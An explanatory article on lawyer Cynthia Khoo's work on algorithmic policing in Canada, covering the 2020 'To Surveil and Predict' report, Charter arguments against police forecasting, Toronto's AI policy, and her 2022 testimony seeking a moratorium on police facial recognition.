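# Cynthia Khoo on algorithmic policing, facial recognition and the legal limits of AI

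## Who is Cynthia Khoo, and what did the 2020 report find about police algorithms in Canada?

Cynthia Khoo is a Canadian lawyer who specialises in technology and human rights. Her subjects include surveillance, abuse on online platforms, legal liability for harm that AI systems cause, and algorithmic policing, which is police use of software that automates surveillance or draws inferences about possible crime from large amounts of data. Robertson, Khoo and Song found in *To Surveil and Predict* (2020), a report of some 180 pages, that several Canadian police forces had begun to buy, build or try out such software. The report covers both what the forces had and what they may legally do with it. Because so little was public, the three authors call their legal analysis prospective and in places hypothetical.

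Khoo has a law degree (J.D.) from the University of Victoria and a master's in law and technology from the University of Ottawa, and she is a member of the Ontario bar. While at Ottawa, she worked as junior counsel at a public-interest technology law clinic and represented it before the Supreme Court of Canada as an intervener, an outside party allowed to argue a point in someone else's case. According to her Citizen Lab biography, she became a fellow in 2018 at the lab, a University of Toronto group that studies digital espionage, censorship and surveillance. From 2021 to 2024 she was also a senior associate at the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law in Washington, where she led work on algorithmic discrimination and worker surveillance. An October 2025 University of Ottawa profile, *Cynthia Khoo*, lists her as a lawyer at Tekhnos Law and a senior fellow at the Citizen Lab.

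Her co-authors were Kate Robertson, a criminal defence lawyer and former Crown prosecutor, and Yolanda Song, a civil litigator who volunteered as a researcher at the University of Toronto's International Human Rights Program. The program published the report jointly with the Citizen Lab. All three women researched and wrote the report, and Khoo and Song collected the primary data. The report does not credit chapters to individuals, so its findings and legal argument belong to all three. Khoo's own opinions have to come from what she has said elsewhere.

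Robertson and colleagues measure police practice against international human rights law and, mainly, the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, the part of the constitution that has bound governments and police since 1982. Among other things, the Charter protects people against unreasonable searches, arbitrary detention and discrimination, and guarantees free expression and peaceful assembly. Someone whose rights the police have breached can ask a court to exclude the evidence. But they point out that if police never disclose a tool in a criminal case, or the accused cannot afford a Charter challenge, a judge may never examine it.

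### How the authors gathered their evidence

In November 2018 the authors sent the same freedom of information request to 24 public bodies: ten municipal police services, seven provincial ministries and seven federal agencies, including the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force. They asked for records going back to January 2013. Officials mostly responded by trying to narrow the requests, taking long extensions, quoting fees that the authors call exorbitant, or claiming privilege, a legal right to withhold records.

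The Citizen Lab's list of what it received, last updated in late September 2020, contains records from ten bodies. Officials had already released some of these records in response to other people's requests. The list has nothing from the RCMP or Ontario, although eight of the 24 recipients of the Citizen Lab's requests were Ontario police services or ministries.

In March 2018 the Toronto police bought a facial recognition system for $451,718. The purchase fell within the dates and terms of the authors' request, but the force gave them no documents about it. The public learned of the system only in May 2019. Other forces may have had good grounds for withholding documents, because investigative privilege covers a police technique if the public does not already know of it and if disclosure could help offenders defeat it. The authors ran out of time to appeal any of the refusals, so no commissioner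 ruled on them.

Song and Khoo filled some of the gaps by holding eight interviews with nine people, four from law enforcement and five who were lawyers, advocates or community workers. They did not interview members of the public who had been subjected to algorithmic policing, because they did not think they could properly consult vulnerable people. Their methods also did not include testing any of the software. Much of the report's account of how particular systems work therefore comes from what the police said about their own tools, and the absence of a tool from the report is only weak evidence that police don't use it. In the accompanying fact sheet, Robertson and colleagues warn that an "x" beside a police force may mean only that they found nothing definite.

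The report sorts algorithmic policing technology into three categories. Location-focused prediction forecasts where and when crime may occur. Person-focused prediction forecasts who may be involved in it, as offender or victim. Algorithmic surveillance collects and processes data automatically without making forecasts. In September 2020, Vancouver was using location-focused prediction, Saskatoon was developing person-focused prediction, and algorithmic surveillance was in use in much of the country. Calgary and Toronto owned software with predictive features but said they had left those features switched off. Overall, the report found that algorithmic policing did not appear to be widespread in Canada.

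### Forecasting places: Vancouver and Toronto

The Vancouver Police Department built its forecasting system with academic researchers and a mapping company, Latitude Geographics. It tested the system on residential break-ins from April to September 2016 and adopted it for routine use in 2017. Most people call the system GeoDASH, but strictly that is the name of the map on which officers see the results, and the algorithm has no name.

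The algorithm uses the type, coordinates, date and time of each past crime. For every two-hour window of the day, it marks the six places where a break-in is most likely, three 100-metre squares and three 500-metre squares. Uniformed officers in marked cars then patrol those places. According to an internal document that the authors obtained, the officers look for suspicious activity, watch the laneways and try to spot known offenders coming into the area. The department may also ask neighbourhood block watches to be extra vigilant.

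Special Constable Ryan Prox, who ran the department's crime analytics unit, described several precautions. The data excludes incidents that began with an officer's own observation, leaving only reports from the public, which make up about 90 per cent of property crime data. This is meant to keep past patrol habits, and any bias in them, from influencing new patrols. If a forecast falls in the Downtown Eastside, where the department worried about over-policing, the system replaces it with the next most likely location. Officers are taught that a forecast does not justify a street check, the practice of stopping people to ask who they are. During the pilot, the department tried to measure whether officers made more street checks inside the forecast squares than outside them, but there were too few checks to tell.

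Khoo has acknowledged some of this. Hemmadi (2020), in *Research group calls for pause on emerging use of algorithmic policing*, reported her as saying that the Vancouver system uses no information about suspects and that officers are trained not to detain anyone based on a prediction alone. Still, the account of the safeguards comes almost entirely from one interview with the official in charge, and the only attempt to check a safeguard against figures produced no answer.

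*Vancouver Police adopt GeoDash to predict property crime* (2017), an article in the Canadian policing magazine Blue Line, relayed the department's statement that the pilot had contributed to a "substantial decrease" in residential break-ins. Robertson and colleagues neither repeat nor dispute this in their account of GeoDASH, but their recommendations, as summarised by the Citizen Lab, say that provinces should require independent peer review and scientific validation before police use any such system. Police sources also told them that forecasting would help forces allocate their resources more efficiently. Khoo responded, in Hemmadi's article, that savings do not justify the human rights problems, which leaves open how large the benefit was. A fall in break-ins during a single six-month pilot cannot by itself show whether the forecasts caused it or whether extra marked cars would have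 had the same effect without them.

GeoDASH has since grown. Esri Canada's *Empowering Vancouver Police*, an undated customer story from a mapping-software vendor, describes officers using it in patrol cars to see incidents within 300 metres, dispatch data, "forecasts" and priority patrol zones in areas where crime is spiking. The Vancouver Police Department also had a public GeoDASH map online in 2026, but that one shows past incidents, by default those from the last seven days. GeoDASH is the name of the map, so its continued use does not prove that the 2017 break-in model still produces the forecasts.

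It was harder to tell whether the Toronto police used the predictive software they owned. They had two IBM packages that the company marketed for crime prediction, but said they used them only for reporting and statistics. A law enforcement representative told the authors that the force did no algorithm-driven predictive policing and had no immediate plans to start, partly because it lacked resources. Yet a 2018 article by Richard Boire, about the force's work with the data firm Environics Analytics, described a model that predicted an area's level of crime from the previous year's crime rate, age, income and types of dwelling. Boire wrote that the predictions helped determine how many officers the force assigned to the area over the next 12 months. The authors report both accounts and classify Toronto as interested in predictive policing, not as using it.

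### Forecasting people: Saskatoon

The Canadian example of person-focused prediction was unusual because it aimed to identify children and teenagers at risk of going missing. The model was the first project of the Saskatchewan Police Predictive Analytics Lab, which the Saskatoon Police Service, the University of Saskatchewan and the provincial government set up in November 2015.

The RCMP initially described the lab as combining data from the RCMP, municipal police and child services to assess each child's risk of going missing and help find those who did. As far as Robertson and colleagues knew in February 2020, the lab was still working with the Saskatoon police's own data, though an agreement would give it access to records from the rest of the province. The model was still in development and had not been deployed. The lab planned to give the finished version to social service agencies,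 a few of which had already tried the model on their own files and reported back. The abstract of the lab's first-year report, *Saskatchewan Police Predictive Analytics Lab missing persons project* (Stockdale, 2019), lists both police and "community safety partners" as the intended users.

The report raised two concerns about the lab's plans. The first was that the lab planned to add social media data, even though Saskatchewan's privacy commissioner had already concluded, in a review of a different information-sharing programme, that such data was too inaccurate to support a judgment about someone's risk. The lab's representative accepted that bad data leads to bad predictions, but the lab kept the plan. The second was that the lab intended to move on to repeat and violent offenders, domestic violence, opioids and people with mental illness who had come into conflict with the law. A risk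 score can be used to send a social worker to a runaway, but applying the same technique to "repeat offenders" comes much closer to the lists of likely criminals that police in Chicago and Los Angeles had drawn up and later abandoned. Prox, in Vancouver, rejected forecasting individuals and told the authors that "ethically, it would be reprehensible to move in that direction."

Khoo did give the lab credit for building its system in-house. She told Hemmadi that the Saskatchewan authorities had done so to avoid the known problems of proprietary software, whose vendors may try to keep its workings secret.

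The University of Saskatchewan's *Missing Person Project* now seems to be over, as it appears among the completed work of the research centre that designed an evaluation framework for it. It is unclear whether the lab itself still operates in 2026. CTV News' *Tool to help Sask. police, case workers with missing youth under development* described a later risk assessment document for care homes to use when a young person disappears, which may or may not be based on the lab's model. The same article reported Saskatoon police figures showing that 20 of 725 addresses accounted for 60 per cent of missing-person calls, and that all 20 were care facilities. Counting calls by address therefore locates much of the problem without giving children risk scores.

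### Surveillance without a forecast

Licence plate readers are the most ordinary of these tools. Infrared cameras, on patrol cars or beside the highway, photograph every passing plate. Software reads the number, checks it against a preloaded list and alerts the officer if there is a match. The system can also log the date, time and place of each sighting, which worries privacy regulators because the log can amount to a record of where people drive. Police in seven provinces were using plate readers in 2020, and Vancouver's still do. The Vancouver Police Department's *2025 Strategic Business Plan Report-Back* (2026) credits them with 65 enforcement actions in 2025, far fewer than the 1,174 tickets that officers wrote in one campaign against high-risk driving. But the number of enforcement actions doesn't measure the effect on privacy, which depends on how many plates the cameras read and stored.

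Several police forces, including Calgary's and Toronto's, also used facial recognition to search their mug-shot databases. Officers in a number of places had tried Clearview AI, which searches billions of photographs taken from the internet.

Calgary's police went further than most in linking the information they already held. At the end of 2012 they paid $1.4 million for a licence from Palantir, an American data company whose software police in Los Angeles had used to single out "chronic offenders". Calgary's police used the software to link their own files and to map crimes and calls, but did not use its predictive features. The linked files covered everyone who dealt with the police, including victims and witnesses, and could record suspects' religious affiliation.

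From those files the force did run social network analysis. Palantir connects two people whenever a recorded event involves both of them. A second program, IBM's i2 Analyst's Notebook, then scores each person's position in the resulting web by several measures:

- Degree counts a person's direct links.
- Closeness is higher the fewer steps it takes to reach everyone else.
- Betweenness reflects how often the shortest path between two other people runs through this one.
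- Eigenvector centrality gives more weight to links with people who are themselves well connected.

Analysts interpret the top scorers as the key players in a group. These measures contain no information about guilt, so the result depends on what the links mean. In a 2014 draft privacy assessment, Calgary's police warned of false associations between innocent people and criminal organisations. The draft proposed a body to oversee the system. An interviewee told Song and Khoo that this body was not operating five years later, and the force disclosed no final policy on the software in response to their request.

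The report's most serious allegation has the least evidence behind it. The authors heard in informal consultations about ICACCOPS, a tool for investigating crimes against children online, which the Ontario Provincial Police had apparently designed and American authorities now ran. By this account, it scans chat rooms, including password-protected ones with as few as two people in them, preserves the conversations and copies them into a database that investigators can search. The provincial force and the Waterloo Regional Police had reportedly used it without a warrant, although intercepting private communications in Canada generally requires one. No freedom of information response mentioned the provincial force's use of it. The authors therefore mostly write that the police "may be" intercepting messages unlawfully, but the summary table in their fact sheet lists the tool under "Yes" without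 qualification.

In one Ontario case where the tool came to light, the prosecutor reportedly conceded that using it was an interception, but planned to argue that police might not need a warrant because the chats were open source material. The Crown then discontinued the case, and no court decided the point.

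## Why does the report say that police predictions can violate constitutional rights?

Robertson and colleagues argue that police forecasting can breach the Charter if police collect or reuse personal data without lawful authority, if the software keeps sending officers to communities they already over-police, or if an officer stops somebody because of a statistic. They mostly write that a practice "may" or "would likely" violate a right, because they are applying existing legal rules to software that Canadian courts had barely considered. They state more firmly that police cannot use a statistical forecast to justify detaining or arresting anyone.

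### Privacy and the reuse of old police data

Section 8 of the Charter protects people against unreasonable search and seizure. It applies when the police intrude on something that a person can reasonably expect to keep private. Courts ask what people should be entitled to expect, so surveillance does not become lawful just because people are used to it. Where section 8 applies, police generally need a judge's permission beforehand and reasonable grounds to believe that they will find evidence of a crime, though there are exceptions for emergencies.

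People keep some of this protection in public. In *R v Spencer* (2014), the Supreme Court of Canada held that police needed a warrant to identify the subscriber behind an internet address, partly because much of what people do online is anonymous. The RCMP maintained that it could monitor social media because anyone can read the posts. Robertson and colleagues reply that a single post reveals little, but software that collects and links thousands of posts can reveal a person's friends, beliefs and habits, and people don't expect the police to compile that information.

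The report goes further on data that police already hold. It argues that section 8 covers what police do with information as well as how they get it, so a force that lawfully took someone's mug shot may still need separate authority to run facial recognition on it. Police files also contain calls about illness, mental health crises and family trouble, and it is far from obvious why police should be able to mine those for patterns. The closest example in the report is a 2012 finding by British Columbia's privacy commissioner that police could not use the public car insurer's driver's licence photographs for facial recognition without a court's authorisation. But the commissioner was applying a provincial privacy statute, not the Charter. The report proposes requiring a warrant to analyse existing data, while accepting that courts and regulators still have to decide what safeguards are needed.

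Sharing data with police creates another constitutional problem. A teacher or social worker who collects information at the request of the police can legally become a police agent. They would then need a warrant, as an officer would, but only law enforcement can apply for one. The report concludes that regular data-sharing of this kind probably cannot be made constitutional without fundamentally changing how schools and social services work.

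The report connects privacy with freedom of expression and peaceful assembly, which section 2 of the Charter protects. Protesters have traditionally relied on the anonymity of a crowd, which facial recognition can take away. The report cites research in which people became more cautious about what they searched for and posted when they thought the government might be watching. That research is about online surveillance in general and did not measure how Canadian police tools affect protests.

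### How biased records feed back into patrols

Section 15 guarantees equal protection and benefit of the law without discrimination. A claimant must show that a government act draws a distinction, in purpose or effect, based on a protected characteristic such as race or disability, and that the distinction perpetuates disadvantage. The claimant does not have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate.

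Robertson and colleagues argue that police forecasting software can violate constitutional rights because it learns from police records, which partly reflect where officers chose to look. In a hypothetical example, districts A and B have the same amount of crime, but officers used to spend more time in A, so A has 60 of the 100 crimes on file and B has 40. The software sends the patrol to the district with more records, and the patrol records ten crimes a month wherever it goes. After ten months, A has 160 records and B still has 40, so A's share has risen from 60 to 80 per cent. This appears to confirm the software's prediction, even though both districts have the same amount of crime.

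The result depends on how the force assigns patrols and which records the software learns from. If the force split its patrols 60 to 40, the new records would split the same way, so A's share would stay at 60 per cent and the old error would persist without growing. If the software learned only from crimes that residents reported, and each district reported five a month, A's share would fall to 55 per cent after ten months and keep moving towards 50. Vancouver excluded incidents initiated by officers from its data for roughly this reason.

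The authors doubt that this is enough. Public reports are skewed too, because some communities are less willing to call the police and police take some callers less seriously. Telling a block watch to expect a burglary may also make residents suspicious of anyone who looks out of place. Both points are plausible, but the authors have no figures for how much either affects Vancouver's forecasts.

The report's evidence for the feedback loop is mainly American. Lum and Isaac (2016) applied the algorithm from PredPol, a commercial forecasting program, to drug offences in Oakland, California. They found that it would target Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) found that at least nine American jurisdictions had probably trained predictive systems on data from periods of unlawful or racially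 biased policing. The Oakland result does not apply directly to Vancouver's break-in forecasts, because victims usually report break-ins, whereas police find most drug offences by looking for them.

The Canadian evidence of bias in the underlying records is better. In *R v Le* (2019), the Supreme Court accepted research showing that police disproportionately target racialised and low-income communities. A Calgary officer also told the report's authors that extra police work in an area "will skew the data".

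But those records came from officers working without algorithms, so one could object that the software is no worse than they are. The authors agree that discrimination predates the software, but they argue that the software hides it behind an appearance of mathematical neutrality, which they call "math-washing", and draws attention away from reforming the police. That is a good reason to inspect the software closely, but it does not establish that patrols discriminate more with forecasts than without them. The authors offer no Canadian comparison of the two.

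A court may well want that kind of evidence. In *Ewert v Canada* (2018), an Indigenous prisoner challenged risk assessment tools that the federal prison service used despite long-standing concerns about cultural bias. The Supreme Court found that the service had breached its statutory duty to take reasonable steps to ensure its information was accurate. But it rejected the section 15 claim because there was not enough evidence that the tools overestimated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners. The case had taken 18 years. Robertson and colleagues therefore suggest reversing the burden of proof in claims of algorithmic bias, so that the state, which has the data and the software, would have to show that a tool does not discriminate. This is their best answer to the complaint that they describe potential violations without measuring harm, but it would require a change in the law.

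### Suspicion has to concern the individual

Section 9 of the Charter protects people against arbitrary detention. An officer who wants to hold someone briefly for investigation needs reasonable suspicion based on objective facts about that person that a judge can examine later. Being in a neighbourhood with many burglaries or belonging to a particular ethnic group is not enough, because it supports only what courts call generalised suspicion.

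A forecast is a generalisation by design. Suppose two people are walking home at night on different streets and behaving the same way. An officer stops one of them, who is in an area where crime is forecast. If the officer would not have stopped that person without the forecast, Robertson and colleagues say, the stop may violate the Charter, because nothing about the person justified it.

The answer is less clear when police have some evidence about the individual as well as a forecast. An officer who sees someone trying door handles has grounds for a stop with or without a forecast. But an officer might see something only slightly odd and act on it because the software has marked the street. The Supreme Court tells judges to consider all the circumstances, and the report does not show that they must ignore a forecast. It does accept that some surveillance tools are specific enough to support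 a stop, such as a plate reader that photographs a car linked to a suspended licence.

Vancouver police said that forecasts only guide patrols, but the authors found no written policy supporting the department's training on street checks. They also point to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's judgment over one's own even when there is reason to doubt it. Studies in other fields suggest that training does not reliably correct this bias. An officer may sincerely believe that someone looked suspicious without noticing that the forecast prompted the thought. This strengthens the case for caution, but it also makes the "but for" test hard to apply, because a judge would have to determine what the officer would have done without the forecast.

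Section 7 of the Charter also gives an accused person the right to make full answer and defence, so prosecutors must disclose relevant information. Khoo and her co-authors want this to include how a tool works, the data behind it, how it weighs different factors and how accurate it was in testing. Vancouver police might have struggled to comply. The officer in charge of their system told the authors that the algorithm rewrote itself every three weeks and that he could check its accuracy but could not say how much weight it gave each factor. The authors think police should not use a tool in ways that affect someone's liberty if they cannot make full disclosure, whether for technical reasons or because of a vendor's trade secret.

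### Two moratoriums and an inquiry

The authors make 20 recommendations and treat seven as urgent. Two of the urgent ones would halt police technology, on different grounds.

One moratorium would cover any technology, accurate or not, that runs algorithms over large sets of historic police data. It would last until a judicial inquiry completed a comprehensive review. The federal government would convene the inquiry to examine what data police hold, how long they keep it and what biases it contains. The inquiry would also give guidance on section 15, because courts had mostly applied it to legislation and had said much less about police conduct.

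The other moratorium would apply to algorithmic policing tools that had not met three conditions, whatever data they used:

- **Reliability:** independent experts have verified that the tool works.
- **Necessity:** the police need it for the task, having considered the alternatives, including doing without it.
- **Proportionality:** the purpose justifies the costs, risks and harms.

Under this moratorium, police could use a tool once it had passed. The authors wanted to start with facial recognition, and Khoo argued for a moratorium on it before a parliamentary committee in 2022. They also called for a complete ban on using algorithmic predictions to justify stops, detentions and arrests. They are not entirely consistent about the moratorium's scope, since they also write that moratoriums are needed on "all algorithmic policing technologies" until full inquiries have taken place.

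The necessity condition matters because there was little evidence that forecasting worked. Robertson and colleagues cite a 2019 review that found only four empirical studies of predictive policing methods and concluded that enthusiasm for them rested on "convincing arguments and anecdotal evidence". The Los Angeles police abandoned LASER, the programme behind their lists of likely offenders, in 2019, after their inspector general audited it and found no clear, reliable data with which to measure its results. This does not show that forecasting causes harm, and later studies could find that it helps. But if the police must show that they need a tool before using it, the lack of evidence counts against them.

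### What Toronto adopted

These ideas had an early test in 2021, when the Toronto Police Services Board, the civilian body that oversees the city's police, drafted a policy on AI. *Submission to the Toronto Police Services Board’s Use of New Artificial Intelligence* (Thomasen, Dunn and Robertson, 2021) described this as the first such effort by a Canadian police service. The Women's Legal Education and Action Fund (LEAF), a Canadian charity that works for gender equality through the law, and the Citizen Lab supported the submission. Khoo signed it and is listed as a reviewer, not a co-author.

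The Toronto Police Services Board approved its policy *Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* in February 2022 and amended it in January 2024. The amended policy sorts new tools into five levels of risk. It prohibits the police from using extreme-risk tools. The police need the board's approval for high- and moderate-risk tools, and must inform the board about low-risk ones. Minimal-risk tools require neither step.

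The table compares the 2021 draft, as the submission described it, with what the submission asked for and what the amended policy contains.

| Issue | 2021 draft | Requested change | Amended policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance | Extreme risk if indiscriminate and covert | Include open and targeted monitoring | Extreme risk, with no requirement that monitoring be covert or indiscriminate |
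| Forecasts that direct patrols | Could be moderate risk | Extreme risk if based on historic police data | High risk |
| Facial recognition | High risk | Stronger limits | High risk |
| No independent validation | Not a high-risk factor | Extreme or high risk if the tool could affect human rights | High risk if the tool would otherwise be moderate |
| Outside experts | Consulted on general procedures | Consulted on every new tool | Consulted on high- and moderate-risk tools |
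| Monitoring of results | At least 12 months | Indefinite for high- and moderate-risk tools | At least 24 months for high risk and 12 for moderate, then indefinitely on selected measures if use continues |

The board changed the draft to be closer to the submission on most of these points, though other people could also comment on it, so the changes may not be due to Thomasen and colleagues. The board did not adopt their main request, an immediate moratorium on tools that fail the tests of reliability, necessity and proportionality. The policy includes a reliability principle, but defines reliability as producing consistent, repeatable outputs, so a tool that made the same mistake every time would meet it. Another principle, which is close to proportionality, says that a tool's benefit to law enforcement must outweigh its risks. On necessity, the chief of police must explain what operational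 need a high- or moderate-risk tool would meet and how it would improve on current practice, but does not have to show that no less intrusive method would work.

Toronto's rule on forecasts about people is stricter than a moratorium. The Toronto Police Services Board classes any application that predicts whether a person or group will offend or reoffend as extreme risk, which rules it out. It also rules out tools that use records from street checks, which are some of the data most exposed to the bias that the 2020 report describes. The board can still approve forecasts about places, and training a tool on the force's own data makes it only a moderate risk unless something else raises the rating. So Toronto could approve the kind of system that Robertson, Khoo and Song wanted to halt until an inquiry had examined the data.

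The rules on detention are looser too. A qualified person must evaluate an AI recommendation before anyone takes consequential action based on it, and tools that help identify people for arrest, detention or questioning count as high risk. Neither rule bars an officer from using a location forecast as one reason for a stop, although the Charter still applies. If AI may have influenced a decision that leads to charges, the police must tell the prosecution. That should help an accused person learn of a forecast, but it doesn't help someone the police stop and then release.

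The chief of police develops the procedures for rating the risk of AI tools and must assess each tool before the force acquires it. Thomasen and colleagues had warned that police might base such ratings on a vendor's marketing material. The policy now requires evidence of accuracy for high- and moderate-risk tools, but a tool that the chief wrongly rates as low risk can go into use without the board's approval. Members of the public can raise concerns through the board's website, and the board's executive director must report a likely misclassification to the board. People can only raise concerns about tools they know exist, so the chief must publish a list of the AI tools in use, which can leave out minimal-risk tools.

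## Why did Khoo ask Parliament to halt police facial recognition?

Khoo asked Parliament in March 2022 to halt police use of facial recognition because she believed nobody had shown that the police needed it or that its benefits justified the harm to people's rights. She also argued that removing the software's racial bias would not solve the problem. With no clear rules in place, officers across Canada had already tried Clearview AI without telling the public.

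### How police used Clearview AI

Clearview, an American company, built its database by copying photographs from social media and other websites without asking the people in them. By 2021 it had about three billion images. Its software converts each face into a set of numbers, which should be similar for two pictures of the same person. When an officer uploads a photograph, the software finds the closest faces and provides links to the pages they came from. Police can use it to find almost anyone whose picture is online, not just people they have already photographed, as with a mug-shot search.

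CBC News reported in December 2021 that Toronto police had used a free trial of Clearview in 84 investigations. At least two of those cases went to court. The RCMP, which paid for licences, initially told the federal privacy commissioner that it was not using Clearview, then admitted that it was.

In February 2021 the federal commissioner and three provincial counterparts found that Clearview had broken Canadian privacy law. The company argued that it needed no consent because the photographs were publicly available. The commissioners replied that the legal exception for such information covers only certain sources, such as directories and newspapers, not social media. They also found that Clearview had no appropriate purpose for collecting the images. Clearview had left the Canadian market in July 2020, but it disputed the findings and did not agree to delete the photographs.

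The federal commissioner concluded in June 2021 that the RCMP had broken the law too, because a government body may not collect personal information from a company that obtained it illegally. The RCMP disagreed that it had to check whether Clearview had obtained the information legally. It had said publicly that it used Clearview to find child victims of sexual exploitation, but the commissioner could link only about 6 per cent of its searches to identifying victims. The RCMP did not account for about 85 per cent of the searches.

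### What Khoo told the committee

Khoo testified in a personal capacity on 21 March 2022, according to *Evidence* (2022), the official transcript of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics. She began with Robert Williams, Nijeer Parks and Michael Oliver, three Black men in the United States whom police had wrongly arrested after relying on facial recognition. She said the same could easily happen in Canada, if it had not already, but she did not cite a Canadian case.

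She then set out four concerns, each with a recommendation.

| Concern | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Facial recognition could entrench discrimination that already exists in the justice system | A judicial inquiry into how police reuse large existing datasets, such as mug shots |
| Even without bias, it would threaten privacy and free expression, and make it easier to stalk women | A national moratorium on police use until someone shows that it is reliable, necessary and proportionate |
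| The public learns of police use mainly from the media, leaks and freedom of information requests | If police do adopt it, advance public notice and comment, algorithmic impact assessments, consultation with marginalised groups and independent oversight |
| Police could use private vendors to get around constitutional limits | Binding standards of privacy and disclosure for companies that collect personal data for police |

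The proposals for an inquiry and a moratorium came from the joint 2020 report, but in her testimony Khoo put more weight on the claim that a system with no bias at all would pose an "equal or even greater threat" to human rights. The more accurate a system is, the better it can identify everyone at a demonstration, or tell a man the name of a woman he saw in the street. Kristen Thomasen, a law professor who testified later that day, agreed that "more perfect surveillance means greater privacy harm and inequity."

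This argument is strongest against cameras that identify people in public. It is weaker when a detective compares a picture of a robber with a file of mug shots, because the main danger to an innocent person is then a false match, which better software makes less likely. The moratorium Khoo proposed would have covered both uses. Her view of which threat matters more is also a judgment, since nobody has measured the two against each other.

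She suggested a similar test for predictive policing, asking whether it would still be a problem if it worked perfectly. Police use it for break-ins and street crime, she said, so even perfect software would catch only certain kinds of people. She mentioned a satirical "white collar" crime map of New York that covered only Manhattan's financial district, and asked why investors weren't rushing to fund that version.

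When members pressed her on how far she wanted to go, Khoo said she had proposed a moratorium instead of a ban to give an inquiry time to decide whether police should use the technology at all, and with what safeguards. In her written draft, which the Citizen Lab published as *Cynthia Khoo Delivers Testimony to the Standing Committee on Access to Information* (2022), she wrote that this "may well mean a complete ban". Before the committee she added "in some cases". When René Villemure asked whether facial recognition meant the end of freedom, she said this was somewhat too broad. Greg Fergus asked why she had not included private companies, and she said her research covered only policing, though there might be good reasons to include them.

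Khoo also argued that it was not too late to act. Clearview had left Canada after the public and the privacy commissioner objected, and the US Federal Trade Commission had begun ordering companies to delete algorithms built on illegally collected data. She advised police to consider building their own software, as the Saskatchewan lab had done, or else to refuse any vendor that would not waive its trade secrets for an independent audit. She wanted the federal privacy commissioner to be able to issue binding orders against companies, because at the time the commissioner had to take them to court.

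### How well do her error figures hold up?

Khoo told the committee that facial recognition was "up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Black and Asian individuals". She also said that it misidentified more than one in three darker-skinned women but worked 99 per cent of the time for white men. These figures come from two studies, and the second did not test whether software could identify anyone.

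The first is a 2019 report by Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tested 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs. When the software had to decide whether two pictures showed the same person, many algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. "Up to 100 times" is therefore correct, but it is the top of the range and comes from one-to-one comparisons. Police usually search one face against many, and in tests of that kind Black women had the highest rates of false matches, though a few of the most accurate algorithms showed no detectable difference between groups. In NIST's later tests, the best algorithms have become more accurate, but many still produce more false matches for some groups than for others, so the amount of bias depends heavily on which product a police force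 buys.

The other study is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Buolamwini and Gebru used commercial software from three companies to label the faces in 1,270 photographs of politicians as male or female. Ana Brandusescu, another witness that day, quoted its error rates of up to 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in 2019, the three products' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to between about 1.5 and 17 per cent. Khoo was right that researchers had found serious racial bias, but she should not have presented these numbers as rates of misidentification, because labelling a woman as a man is a different mistake from confusing her with another woman.

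Even a low error rate can produce many false matches in a large search. Suppose police search a database of a million faces for a man who robbed a shop, and the software wrongly matches two strangers once in every 100,000 comparisons. The search will return about ten innocent people. If the robber is in the database, he is at best one of about 11 candidates, and if he isn't, all the candidates are innocent.

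A stricter setting of one false match per million comparisons would return one innocent candidate on average, with a 63 per cent chance of at least one, but it would also miss more true matches. If the database consisted of people from a group with ten times the usual rate of false matches, the expected number would go back up to ten. At the one-in-a-million rate, a search of three billion images would return about 3,000 innocent people. Some police systems list the closest faces however poor the match, so every search produces a candidate.

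### The case for using it

Carole Piovesan, a privacy lawyer who appeared alongside Khoo, told the committee to regulate facial recognition "with a scalpel, not an axe." Her examples of its benefits, none of which involved the police, were unlocking a phone, securing a payment and helping hospital staff monitor a patient who cannot speak. She wanted stricter rules for riskier uses, the approach taken in the European Union's AI Act. She also asked whether outside experts should check the systems and whether there should be "no-go zones".

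The two lawyers disagreed less than their slogans suggest. Khoo agreed that detailed rules were needed, but said that lawmakers needed time to work them out and that it was reasonable to stop police use of facial recognition in the meantime.

Toronto police said in 2019 that their mug-shot system had found possible matches for about 60 per cent of the images they searched, and that about 80 per cent of those matches led them to identify an offender. According to CBC News, Clearview helped the same force identify or confirm four suspects, 12 victims and two witnesses. A moratorium would therefore do some harm, including to victims. But these figures don't show how many of the same people detectives would have found without the software, and Khoo's necessity test would require the police to show that.

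Another objection is that people are also poor at matching unfamiliar faces, as Rob Jenkins, a psychologist at the University of York in England, told the committee on 4 April 2022. In a 2014 study he co-wrote with White and others, Australian passport officers accepted 14 per cent of photographs that showed someone other than the person in front of them. If police stop using the software, they will still rely on witnesses and officers, who also make mistakes and have biases.

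But Jenkins's evidence also casts doubt on the usual safeguard of having an officer check the computer's suggestion. The software picks out the people who look most like the suspect, so the officer has to compare faces, which people find difficult, in the cases where it is hardest.

### What happened after the committee reported

The committee published *Facial Recognition Technology and the Growing Power of Artificial Intelligence* in October 2022, with 19 recommendations. It called for a moratorium on federal police and Canadian industry using facial recognition unless they consulted the privacy commissioner or had a judge's authorisation. It also wanted the law to ban companies from taking Canadians' pictures from the internet to fill facial recognition databases.

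According to a note on the page with Khoo's testimony, the committee's findings and recommendations "appear to be informed by" it and by the 2020 report. The resemblance is clear, but the committee's moratorium also covered industry and required less of the police than hers did. Police could satisfy it by consulting the commissioner, without proving that they needed the technology.

The federal government did not impose a moratorium. Its privacy and AI bill, which included the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, was already before Parliament but died in January 2025. A halt limited to federal police would not have bound municipal forces, which were the main users. Toronto and Calgary used facial recognition, and Khoo had told the committee that Edmonton had just signed a contract for it with the Japanese company NEC and that York and Peel, two regional forces near Toronto, were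 planning to buy it.

York and Peel launched a shared system in 2024. In December 2025, Edmonton police began a trial of body cameras that could compare the faces of people near an officer with a watch list of roughly 7,000 people. Officers in the trial did not receive alerts on the street, but the technology came much closer to identifying people in public than a mug-shot search.

Meanwhile, Clearview was fighting provincial privacy commissioners, who had ordered it in December 2021 to stop collecting images of people in their provinces and to delete those it had. The British Columbia Supreme Court upheld that province's order in December 2024. In *(Un)forced Errors*, Khoo, Israel and Robertson (2026) argue that many surveillance companies build their business around police customers, citing a 2026 British Columbia Court of Appeal judgment in the Clearview dispute.

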